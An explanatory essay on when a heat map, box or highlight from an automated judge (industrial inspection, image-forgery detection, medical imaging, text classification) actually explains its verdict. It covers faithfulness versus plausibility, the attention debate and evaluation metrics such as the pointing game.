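# When Is Pointing to a Location a Genuine Explanation of a Judgment?

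## Rejections, verdicts and the ways a model can point

An automated judge is a model that accepts, rejects or scores an input, and its decision is called a verdict. These judges inspect parts on production lines, screen photographs for forgery, grade the output of image generators, and read essays or the step-by-step records of software agents. Many also mark a location, using a heat map over the photograph, a box, a grid cell, a highlighted passage or a step number. The location is sometimes the reason for the verdict, as a reader would naturally assume, but sometimes it only shows where a fault lies or where a person would have looked for one.

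Online retail shows why people want such judges. A buyer can now fake a photograph of damaged goods at almost no cost and ask for a refund. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, described a man in Hunan who faked pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected refunds on more than 100 orders and resold the undamaged fruit. A court convicted him of fraud. Factories have long wanted to catch defective parts before customers do, and developers of image generators want to know which generated pictures contain distorted objects or don't match part of the prompt.

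In all these settings a judge could return a bare number, and many do. The difficulty is what anyone can do with the number next. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, who built a detector for faked marketplace photographs, describe it as something "a moderator cannot show and an appeal cannot cite". A clothing seller in the *Workers' Daily* report had run a suspicious photograph through an AI tool, which indicated that the picture might be a composite. What made the buyer back down was that she listed, one by one, the things that looked wrong in it. (The buyer applied again the next day, and the platform paid.)

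According to Du, Ku and colleagues (2026) in *VIEScore2*, most evaluators of generated images give a score without identifying the regions that support it, which is little help to someone trying to repair the image. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) argue in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a prediction alone is no longer enough when a clinician, engineer or auditor has to question it. They say the usual remedy is to train the strongest classifier available, attach a heat map, and present the map as showing the model's reasoning. They warn that such a map can look sensible and still miss the regions that drive the decision.

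Suppose a shop photographs its mugs before shipping them, and one mug has a scratched handle and a shop sticker on its side. Model A rejects the mug because of the scratch. Model B rejects it because of the sticker, perhaps because the rejected mugs in its training photographs all came from a shelf where everything had a sticker. Both models return a score of 0.9, where 1 means certain rejection. If we edit the scratch out of the photograph and run the models again, A's score drops to 0.1 and B's stays at 0.9. If we instead remove only the sticker, B's score drops and A's doesn't change.

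On the original photograph, the scores of A and B are indistinguishable, and both verdicts are correct because the mug is scratched. But B will reject sound mugs that have stickers and pass scratched mugs that have none.

### Where a location comes from

A location can arise in three ways. Someone can compute it from the model after the verdict, the model can output it alongside the verdict, or the model can compute the verdict from it.

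Most research on explaining vision models takes a finished model and computes the location afterwards, as Akhtar (2023) found in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*. An attribution method assigns each feature of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph, a number for its contribution to the model's output. A picture of those numbers is called an attribution map or saliency map, terms Akhtar treats as synonyms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many maps would fit the same output, because a photograph with a million pixels requires a million numbers, all derived from that one output. Each method therefore needs its own definition of importance.

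In a gradient map, a pixel's importance is the score's sensitivity to it, meaning how much the score would change if that pixel alone changed by a tiny amount. This describes how the model behaves on images very close to the original photograph, which may not match what would happen if the whole scratch disappeared.

Class activation mapping produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which registers some kind of pattern at each position. The method adds the grids together, weighting each by its importance to the class in question. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) took those weights from gradients, which let the method work on many more kinds of network. The resulting map is blurry because it has few cells, 14 by 14 in two standard networks of the time, and software stretches them over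 the full photograph.

Occlusion works without access to the model's internals. It covers one patch of the photograph at a time, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. RISE, a related method, applies many random masks and gives more weight to those under which the model's confidence stays high.

Attention maps come from transformers, networks that split an image into patches and compute attention weights at each layer, which measure how strongly each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch fed into the output. As Jia and colleagues note, the model never performs that multiplication when it makes a prediction, although it does use the weights.

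Similar methods exist for text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes highlighting as the result of scoring each word or word fragment by deleting it, taking gradients or reading attention weights. All of these methods produce read-out locations. The verdict exists before anyone computes the map, and computing the map doesn't change it.

A stated location, by contrast, is part of the judge's output. Du and colleagues built VIEScore2, an evaluator that divides a generated picture into a 16 by 16 grid and returns quality scores from 0 to 10 with a list of the defective cells. The list is ordinary text (row 5, columns 8 and 9, and so on) because the underlying model takes in pictures and writes text. Part of its training rewards overlap between the cells it lists and the cells that annotators marked. A separate reward depends on how close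 its score comes to the reference score. Neither reward requires the score to depend on the cells. The score may be based on the listed cells, or the model may have learned scoring and locating defects as two separate tasks, and the output would look the same either way. The same uncertainty applies to a judge that names the step at which a software agent went wrong or quotes the offending passage of an essay.

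Some systems find the location first and calculate the verdict from it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) describes an anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal examples look like and scores departures from them. Its network turns a photograph into a small grid of positive numbers and adds them up to get the anomaly score, so each cell's contribution is known and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes a similar detector that measures how far each patch of an image departs from normal variation and averages the highest patch scores to get the image's score.

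Whether a location is read out or built in depends on the network as well as the method. Selvaraju and colleagues show that in the restricted type of network for which class activation mapping was first designed, the class score is exactly the average of the map's values, so the map is part of the calculation. On other networks, Grad-CAM produces a similar-looking picture that the model never used. Some scores depend only partly on a map. In *GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026), a factory inspection model's score is half the highest value in its anomaly map and half the strength of its worded choice between "normal" and "defect", once both are on a common scale. A mark over the map's peak would account for only the first half.

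Even with a fully built-in map, the arithmetic guarantees only that the score came from the grid, not that the value in a given cell came from the matching spot in the photograph. Each cell draws on a surrounding area, its receptive field, which can be as large as the image. Liznerski and colleagues varied the size of the receptive field on photographs of manufacturing defects. As it grew from about a sixteenth of the image to the whole image, agreement between the maps and the annotated defects fell from 0.88 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the general point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

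### What a mark can assert

Someone who shows a mark to a buyer, an engineer or an appeals panel may be claiming any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

The mark may mean that the mug has a fault at that spot. This is a statement about the mug, so anyone with the photograph, or better the mug itself, can check it without knowing anything about the model.

When a model rejects an item and points to a scratch on its handle, the pointing may mean that the verdict depended on the scratch. This is a claim about the model, so examining the handle can't settle it. Someone has to change the model or its input, for example by editing out the scratch and running the model again.

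Pointing to a location may also be meant to convey what is wrong there and why it counts against the input. That requires a description and a standard. For example, the line on a mug's handle is a scratch in the glaze, not a stray hair, and the shop does not sell mugs with scratches of that length. A box around the handle conveys neither. Manufacturers know this distinction well. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) distinguishes detecting an irregularity on a part from deciding that the part is unacceptable.

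Zhou and colleagues list four questions that users of industrial inspection systems care about: whether there is an anomaly, where it is, what type it is, and why it is an anomaly. These are sensible questions for someone who has to deal with the part, but they are all about the part, and none is about what the model's decision depended on. Model B could answer all four correctly. Suppose B has also learned to draw boxes, from photographs in which people had outlined the faults, and that it outlines the scratch and adds the words "scratched handle, below standard". The box is in the right place and the words are true, but B would have rejected the mug even without the scratch.

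### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of this literature relies on two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. A map of marked locations is therefore plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people expect or have annotated, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the verdict depended on. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Researchers agree on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness but dispute how much plausibility should count.

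A map that highlights the scratch is plausible for both models, because any shop assistant would point to the scratch, but it is faithful only for A. A map that highlights the sticker would be faithful for B. A customer would find it absurd, but B's developers need it because it shows them what to fix.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Suppose a model makes decisions, and a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes explanations of them. The second component learns to produce what people would say, but nothing in its training ties it to how the first one works. They consider a court that receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation for it. If the court takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may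 be the worst outcome.

A detector trained on a real dataset behaved much like model B. Roughly a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner. Liznerski and colleagues trained their detector to treat horses as the anomaly, so one would expect its maps to highlight horses. On some photographs, the watermark scored high and the rest of the image, including the horse, scored low. On others, the detector responded strongly to bars and fences, because many of the horses were jumping over bars or standing behind fences. These maps are bad if judged by how well they agree with annotated horses, but they revealed the problem, and a developer who saw them could clean the training data.

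The mug example is simpler than most real cases because each model depends on one thing. A judge might respond to a combination of regions, and a map with one number per pixel cannot show that two regions mattered only together. Sun gives an example from automated fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each word separately misses that match. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses something by simplifying the model, so a critic can always find an input on which a given method fails. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or input than declare it faithful or unfaithful in general.

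## Why a location may not be a reason

Suppose an attribution map for model A is perfectly faithful. It marks the top of the mug's handle, and A's verdict depended on that area and nothing else in the photograph. The area contains the scratch, but also the glaze, the curve of the handle and a reflection from the lamp. The map shows where the cause is, but not what in the area mattered or why it counted against the mug.

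### One region, several verdicts

The best-known form of this argument comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She grants that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but argues that it doesn't show what the classifier does with the parts it uses. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the first explains the husky label no better than the second explains the flute label. Rudin attributes the similarity to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges, which are in the same place for every class. She also objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct class, because readers who never see the flute map will overrate the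 husky map.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, a version of Rudin's example follows from arithmetic. If the judge's output is a probability, then P(accept) = 1 − P(reject), and a tiny change to a pixel x moves the two by equal amounts in opposite directions:

∂P(accept)/∂x = −∂P(reject)/∂x

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the original gradient method as setting each pixel's intensity on the map to the magnitude of its gradient, without the sign. The maps for "accept" and "reject" are therefore identical. Occlusion keeps the sign, so if covering the handle lowers the score for rejection, the handle counted against the mug. But we still don't know whether the problem was a scratch, an odd colour or the handle's shape.

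*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), applies the argument to medicine. A bright region on a chest X-ray may contain a cloudy patch of lung, part of the heart's outline and a texture from the scanner, and a doctor can't tell from the heat map which of these the model responded to. They concluded that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection from bias that supporters hope for, at least in decisions about individual patients.

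Doctors often feel that they understand such a map anyway. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) suggest why in *The XAI alignment problem*, using a model that grades brain tumours from scans. The doctor sees only a highlighted region and a grade, and supplies the steps between them: the region shows enhancement (tissue that brightens after an injection of contrast agent), and enhancement is a sign of a high-grade tumour. When the region makes medical sense, doctors do this without noticing. When the map highlights tissue outside the tumour, they can't supply these steps, even if the model has found a real correlation still unknown to medicine. So a heat map seems to explain most when its reader already knows the explanation. In an earlier study by the same group, neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed some relevant features to maps that included irrelevant ones, which were confusing. Some doctors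 also asked why the AI had highlighted these regions and not other plausible ones.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If I point at two nuts and say "that is called two", you may think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Pointing doesn't settle whether I mean the objects, their colour, their shape or their number. People can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the conversation. Readers of a heat map don't have that context, so they have to guess which property of the highlighted area is meant.

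Rudin's argument has a limit, though, because a location can rule out explanations. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* argues that saliency maps are better at exposing a wrong focus than at explaining a decision. It cites a review of models that detected covid-19 from chest X-rays. Some of them used a marker outside the lungs which showed that the image came from a portable machine, and patients who need a portable machine tend to be sicker. The marker could not be a sign of disease in the lungs, so its location was enough to show that these models were flawed. A map that highlighted only the lungs would not have shown that a model was sound. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks, Ghassemi still sees a use for AI explanations in auditing systems for flaws and biases, probably for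 this reason.

### Rejected rather than what?

People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of saliency maps on this observation. One axis separates the pointwise question "why husky?" from the contrastive question "why husky and not shih-tzu?". The other is how fine the categories are, so "why husky?" differs from "why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture might be a good answer for someone asking why the animal is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but irrelevant to someone asking why it is a dog and not a cat. If the question isn't stated, the same map can be read as an answer to either.

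They also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness miss contrast because they black out the marked pixels and measure the score of only one class. A map passes if the husky score drops, even if the shih-tzu score drops just as far, in which case the region may only have shown that the animal was a dog. Their alternative tests a map meant to explain why the model gave class B a higher probability than class A. It blacks out the top 10% of the marked pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and records f_A − f_B at each step, where f is the model's probability for a class. If the region distinguished the two classes, f_A should rise above f_B as the region disappears. The map's score is the area under the curve of these differences.

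If the only verdicts are accept and reject, the contrastive score adds nothing to the ordinary test as an answer to "why rejected?", because f_accept − f_reject equals 1 − 2·f_reject. Other contrasts are more interesting. The owner of the mug may want to know why the judge rejected it for a scratch and not a chip, which is the finer-grained question in the taxonomy, with "defective" as the group and types of defect as the classes. She may want to know why this mug failed when the one next to it, also scratched, passed, and the answer might be the length of the scratch. Or she may want to know why the judge rejected a mug that it would have passed last month, and the answer might be that someone lowered the threshold for rejection from 0.95 to 0.8. The same box around the handle could accompany all of these rejections, even though the answer to the last question isn't anywhere in the photograph.

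*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that a contrastive explanation would be especially useful to physicians if it also included the values that would have led to a different result. For a mug, that might be "we would have accepted a scratch under two millimetres". A contrastive map comes closer to addressing the right question, but it still shows only locations and cannot state the two-millimetre threshold.

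### Faults that are nowhere in particular

Many faults, unlike those discussed so far, have no specific location. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of factory photographs that separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and contamination, from logical anomalies, which break a rule about the whole image. One product is a bag of screws, nuts and washers. A bag with too few nuts is defective even though every nut in it looks normal and no patch of the photograph is anomalous. Someone who has to mark the fault could outline the nuts that are there, the empty space, or the whole bag, but any of these choices would be a convention.

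Their detector handles this by using an existing segmentation model to count the instances of each named part. It compares the counts with those in normal images and reports the part whose count contributes most to the anomaly score, for example "label: 0 vs. 2". It also displays masks of the instances it found. The explanation here has to come from the counts, because the masks can't show a missing part. When the label count is zero, there is no label to outline, and when there are too few nuts, the masks would cover nuts that have nothing wrong with them.

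Another part of the same detector shows how a verdict can rest on evidence from the entire frame. It breaks the image into N elements e₁ to e_N, such as small patches of colour, projects each onto many random directions u_k, and computes

φ_{k,l} = (1/N) · (number of elements with u_k·e_i ≤ θ_{k,l})

for a series of thresholds θ_{k,l}. Each φ is the share of patches that fall below some threshold. It records how often patterns occur and discards where they occur, so if someone shuffled the colour patches, φ would stay the same. An image is suspicious if its shares differ from those of normal images. One could still draw a map of this score, since every patch contributes its 1/N, but a bright spot on the map would misrepresent a judgment about proportions.

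A fault is also hard to locate when it lies in the relation between parts. If the shop requires the logo to face away from the handle, a mug can fail even though its logo and handle are both perfect. In a software agent's step-by-step record, the fault may be an omission. If the agent never ran the tests, a judge that has to name a step must choose between the point where the tests should have come and the point where the agent declared the work finished.

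An absence can have a location in an image if the image represents it as a visible pattern. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* presents heat maps that are supposed to highlight "absent lung sliding", a sign of a collapsed lung. The images plot one line of tissue over time, and a lung that doesn't slide produces a pattern of straight stripes called the barcode sign, which a heat map can highlight.

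These cases conflict with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind the use of heat maps as explanations, namely that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They don't endorse the assumption, and conclude only that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. When a judgment depends on a statistic over the whole frame, no part matters more than the others. When it depends on the relation between a logo and a handle, the two don't contribute independently, since neither is a fault without the other.

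### Why agreement with people doesn't settle it

A map is faithful if the region it marks matches the region that the verdict depended on. Overlap scores and the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the region that people annotated, instead compare the map with the annotation. A good match between the map and the annotation is therefore no evidence of what the verdict depended on, unless further evidence connects that region to one of them.

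Sometimes other tests have shown that the map is faithful, and then its agreement with people is evidence that the model uses what people use. *VisFIS* (2022) states that agreement between human and model explanations can show similar reasoning only if the model's explanations are faithful. Without evidence of faithfulness, an overlap score can be high for an unfaithful map and low for a faithful one, as it would be for model B. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this "the pitfall of plausibility".

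Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests, because people who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. They would also exclude human labels of the right answer, because an explanation method should work on the model's wrong decisions too. Nor do they accept users' improved performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked.

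Explaining a verdict is easily confused with locating an object because the two look almost identical in practice. Jin and colleagues point out that researchers who train models to locate objects without marked examples often use class activation mapping and score the results by overlap with human annotations, and that researchers who explain classifiers do the same. But the tasks have different purposes. People ask for an explanation to understand the model, check a decision or look for bias, not merely to obtain a location. A good localization score therefore reflects what the model can do, and Jin and colleagues object to reporting it as a merit of the explanation.

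Jin and colleagues go further and argue that developers shouldn't optimize explanations for plausibility at all. In human conversation, a sensible explanation usually comes with a sensible conclusion. If a developer trains a system to produce sensible-looking maps whether or not its verdict is right, users lose that signal. They will either trust wrong verdicts or, once they notice, stop trusting the maps. Jin and colleagues want plausible maps to accompany correct verdicts and odd maps to accompany errors. This seems right to me for checking verdicts, but the imaginary punctuation system would meet that standard too, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

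Experiments also suggest that plausible maps and better behaviour do not always go together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of using annotations of the relevant foreground to train image models. The training objectives that most improved the models' behaviour were not necessarily those that most improved the plausibility of their maps. Plausibility improved most clearly with objectives that directly pushed the maps onto the foreground, which is roughly what one would expect when training targets the property being measured.

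Papers are describing explanations more carefully, but the way they evaluate them has not kept up. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, correctly treats overlap with annotations as a measure of plausibility. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) warns that explanations can persuade without being faithful to the model's reasoning. But its first remedy is to validate them against experts' annotations of lesions, which tests plausibility and doesn't address that concern. For *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, found that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and gave them an average "clinical plausibility" of 4.39 out of 5. That label is more careful, but all 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review can't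 show whether the maps look any worse when the model is wrong.

### The dispute over attention

Language model researchers debated many of these issues in 2019, when many papers presented attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

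Neither held consistently. On most of the text classification tasks, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged between about 0.35 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and on one task it was close to 0.1. Jain and Wallace then kept a trained model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left its output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on the word "waste". With the altered weights it fell on "was", and the prediction was still 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible.

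Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the search. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, which doesn't show that any actual model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that Jain and Wallace had set too high a standard, because attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

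Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on several datasets, though the attention usually couldn't move as far as in the earlier search without affecting predictions. They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that peaks at 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 when every word counted equally, and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original attention had evidently captured something about which words were useful. On two news datasets, fixing the attention to be uniform made almost no difference to the original models, and they dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

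Later work did not settle the question. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that we cannot tell whether very different attention is a legitimate alternative or a trick unless we know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

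In the example of the two mugs, models A and B give the same score for different reasons, but the existence of B doesn't make a map of A's scratch false. Similarly, a second model that attends to "was" doesn't prove that the first one ignored "waste". But Jain and Wallace's result does show that nobody can infer the reason from the attention weights and the prediction alone. Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention maps are good for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the model and observing the effect.

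One way to avoid the problem might be to build a judge that can't see anything outside the mark. A selector highlights part of a text, and a predictor makes the decision from the highlighted words alone. Researchers commonly accept these highlights as faithful because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, showed that such highlights can still explain nothing. The selector might make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one verdict and the end for the other. To see whether this was possible, they tried to predict several systems' decisions from the pattern of highlighting, with the words removed. On film reviews they scored 69 for one system, where guessing would score 50. They note that the predictor could have used the pattern, but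 that this result doesn't prove it did.

A subtler failure can occur without any code. Suppose a reviewer writes that a film about the history of Iran was interesting, "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector could base its decision on "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", from which the predictor is likely to reach the same verdict. The highlight looks sensible and was the predictor's only input, but the decision was based on a different word. A judge of mugs could do the same by rejecting a mug because of its sticker and then cropping the photograph to a scratch. Someone disputing the rejection could then argue about the scratch without ever addressing the reason for it.

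### When a location is enough

Still, people sometimes need only a location. *An explainable self-attention deep neural network for detecting mild cognitive impairment* describes a model that examines drawings from a cognitive test in which patients draw a clock showing 11:10. For one patient, the heat map highlights the hands, which show 12:55. The mistake is that the hands don't match the instruction, and a heat map can't show the instruction or the mismatch. But anyone who already knows the instruction will see the mistake as soon as they look at the hands, so the location is the only other information they need.

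The same holds when a customer returns a mug. If the shop doesn't take back scratched mugs and a box shows the clerk a scratch, the clerk has a complete reason to refuse the return. It doesn't matter whether the model's verdict depended on the scratch, because the clerk can now reach the verdict without the model. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* takes a similar position on medical software, that physicians needn't understand every step of a network if they can check its output by eye, as they can with the outline of an organ. Its requirements are much stricter when the output is a diagnosis.

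This reply is sound, but it justifies only the rejection of one mug, and the clerk learns nothing from it about the next. If the judge is model B, some scratched mugs will still be accepted, and no box will reveal them because nobody looks for marks on accepted mugs. The reply also fails when the viewer doesn't know the rule, as a study of birdwatching shows.

### Adding "what" to "where"

Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, asked 336 students with no expertise in birds to learn to tell similar species apart. After each guess, some students saw only the correct answer, some also saw a heat map, and some saw labelled arrows. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand to mark the same features as the arrows, so the locations were as good as they could be and the main difference was the words. Students who saw heat maps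 learned no faster than those who saw only the correct answer, while those who saw labelled arrows needed significantly fewer trials.

The same researchers interviewed experts and found that they circle a region and then describe it. One birdwatcher identified a Bell's vireo by a bill "slightly thicker" than a warbler's and by faint markings around the eye, then explained how a gray vireo would differ. Such explanations include the location, the feature and the contrast.

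Several methods try to identify the feature the model used as well as its location. Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on a technique that divides the model's output score backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until the shares reach the pixels. The newer method follows only the part of the score that passes through a chosen unit, so it produces a separate map for each unit. To find out what a unit stands for, the user looks at other images in which it contributed strongly. If they all show thin lines on glaze, the unit's map on the mug probably marks a scratch. A person still has to name the feature, and may get it wrong. A unit that responds to any thin bright line would look like a scratch detector if none of the images showed another such line, such as a hair on a mug.

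Pazzani and colleagues trained a network to recognize features such as wing bars along with the species, and then made a separate Grad-CAM map for each feature. Each map links a named feature to a location, but the network could recognize a wing bar without using it to identify the bird. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* combines relevance maps of the brain with measurements of tissue thickness and volume, and turns them into written reports. It acknowledges that this doesn't capture the network's whole decision process. In both cases, the added words describe the bird or the brain, and showing that they also describe the decision takes further work.

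The counting detector of Li and colleagues comes closer, because the count it reports is a term in its anomaly score. The detector classes an anomaly as logical when its evidence about composition and counts outweighs its evidence about local damage, and then names the most unusual count. But the composition evidence could have contributed more to the verdict than the count did. In that case, "Label: 0 vs. 2" would be a true statement about the product and a good reason to reject it, but not the main reason the detector rejected it.

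## Comparing the marked region with human annotations

Researchers often test attribution maps on photographs in which people have outlined the object or the fault. A map scores well if it is brightest inside the outline. These tests are popular partly because large collections of outlined photographs already exist, and researchers don't have to retrain the model or edit any pictures.

### The pointing game

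The best-known of these tests comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which proposed a new kind of map and needed a way to compare it with older ones. To play the game for dogs, take a photograph that contains a dog and compute the classifier's map for "dog". Find the single highest point on the map. If it lies in the region that annotators marked as a dog, or no more than 15 pixels outside it, count a hit. Otherwise count a miss. After going through all the photographs with dogs in them, calculate

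accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The final score is the average over all categories of object, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

The 15-pixel margin allows for the imprecision of coarse maps. The class activation maps in the 2016 experiments had only 7 cells along their shorter side, so on a photograph 224 pixels high, each cell was 32 pixels high. But the margin is far more lenient for small targets than for large ones. It expands a box of 10 by 10 pixels to 40 by 40, sixteen times the area, but increases the area of a box 200 pixels across by only about a third.

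The new map scored highest on the PASCAL VOC photographs. With a network called GoogleNet, it reached 85.1%, compared with 80.8% for class activation mapping and 79.3% for gradients. On a harder subset, where the object filled less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present, the new map scored 72.3%, class activation mapping 61.9% and gradients 61.4%.

These results are about finding objects in crowded scenes, which is what the game was meant to measure. By design, the game's scoring excludes whether the classifier's answer was right. The map is always for the category that the annotators named, even if the classifier doesn't detect it in the picture.

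In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people couldn't see the change, but the network now gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the dog's breed about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. Both maps would presumably count as hits in a pointing game, but neither explains why the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

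### Measuring more than the peak

The pointing game uses one pixel and ignores the rest of the map. The energy-based version instead asks what share of the map's total brightness lies inside the annotated region R. If M(p) is the map's value at pixel p,

share = (sum of M(p) over pixels in R) / (sum of M(p) over all pixels)

This number depends heavily on the size of the target. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, tested their own map on everyday photographs and on brain scans with tumours. Its median share was 78% on the photographs and under 5% on the scans, which looks like a collapse. But the objects in the photographs filled 44% of the frame on average and the tumours about 3%. Dividing each share by the target's share of the image gives a ratio called lift, which is 1 for a uniformly grey map. Median lift was 1.71 on the photographs and 2.31 on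 the scans, so relative to chance the map was more concentrated on the tumours. (For an object that fills 44% of the frame, lift can't exceed about 2.25 however good the map is.)

A third measure, intersection over union, compares two regions, so researchers first convert the graded map into a region by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, such as half the maximum. They then divide the area this region shares with the annotation by the total area the two cover. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

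The measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders. On the everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' map had the best pointing accuracy of the ten they compared, 94.7%, but an average overlap of only 26%. Grad-CAM++ had a lower pointing accuracy, 88.2%, but the best overlap, 43%, because a diffuse map fills a large box better than a compact map does. The order also reversed in 2016, when the researchers drew boxes from their maps. The version that had won the pointing game failed to reach an overlap of 0.5 on 57% of images, while a simpler version that had lost to it failed on 39%.

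An explanation may not need to fill the annotated box. If a classifier recognizes a dog from its head, a faithful map covers only the head and overlaps poorly with an outline of the whole dog.

### Letting a map reject a class

None of these measures works on a sound mug, because nobody has outlined anything on it. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed a related gap in the pointing game, which tests only maps for objects that are present. In their modified version, they make a map for each of the classifier's five most probable classes. If a map's highest value falls below a set threshold, they reject that class, which counts as a hit when the object is absent. Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and the winner of the original game scored 60.3%.

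The change makes sense for locating objects, but it creates a bad incentive for explaining verdicts. Suppose model B rejects a sound mug because of its sticker. A faithful map for "reject" would highlight the sticker, and the modified game would count this as a miss because the mug has no fault to point to. A blank map would count as a hit, even though it wouldn't show the developer that the sticker caused the rejection. A blank map is reasonable when the class was the model's distant fifth guess, but misleading when it was the model's confident answer.

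### What a hit or a miss can mean

For the mug with both a scratched handle and a sticker, an annotator in the original game draws a box around the scratch. A faithful map of model A peaks inside the box and scores a hit, while a faithful map of model B peaks on the sticker, well outside the box, and scores a miss.

Suppose someone makes another map of B with a method that mostly picks out sharp lines. The scratch is the sharpest line in the photograph, so this map scores a hit. If the shop chose between the two methods by their scores on B, it would choose the method that misdescribes the model.

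A miss can therefore mean either that the map misrepresents what the model used, or that the map is accurate and the model used the wrong part of the image. The score is the same in both cases, even though the first calls for a better map and the second for a better model. In one example from the 2016 experiments, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet. The paper calls this a typical failure and attributes it to how often the two objects appear together. But a network trained on such pictures may well use the faucet as evidence of a sink, and if it does, the map was correct.

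Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, give an example where the second reading seems more likely. A detector mistook a dog for a bird, and their method traced the mistake to the sky behind the dog. An annotator would have outlined the dog, so a map that peaked on the sky would miss the outlined region.

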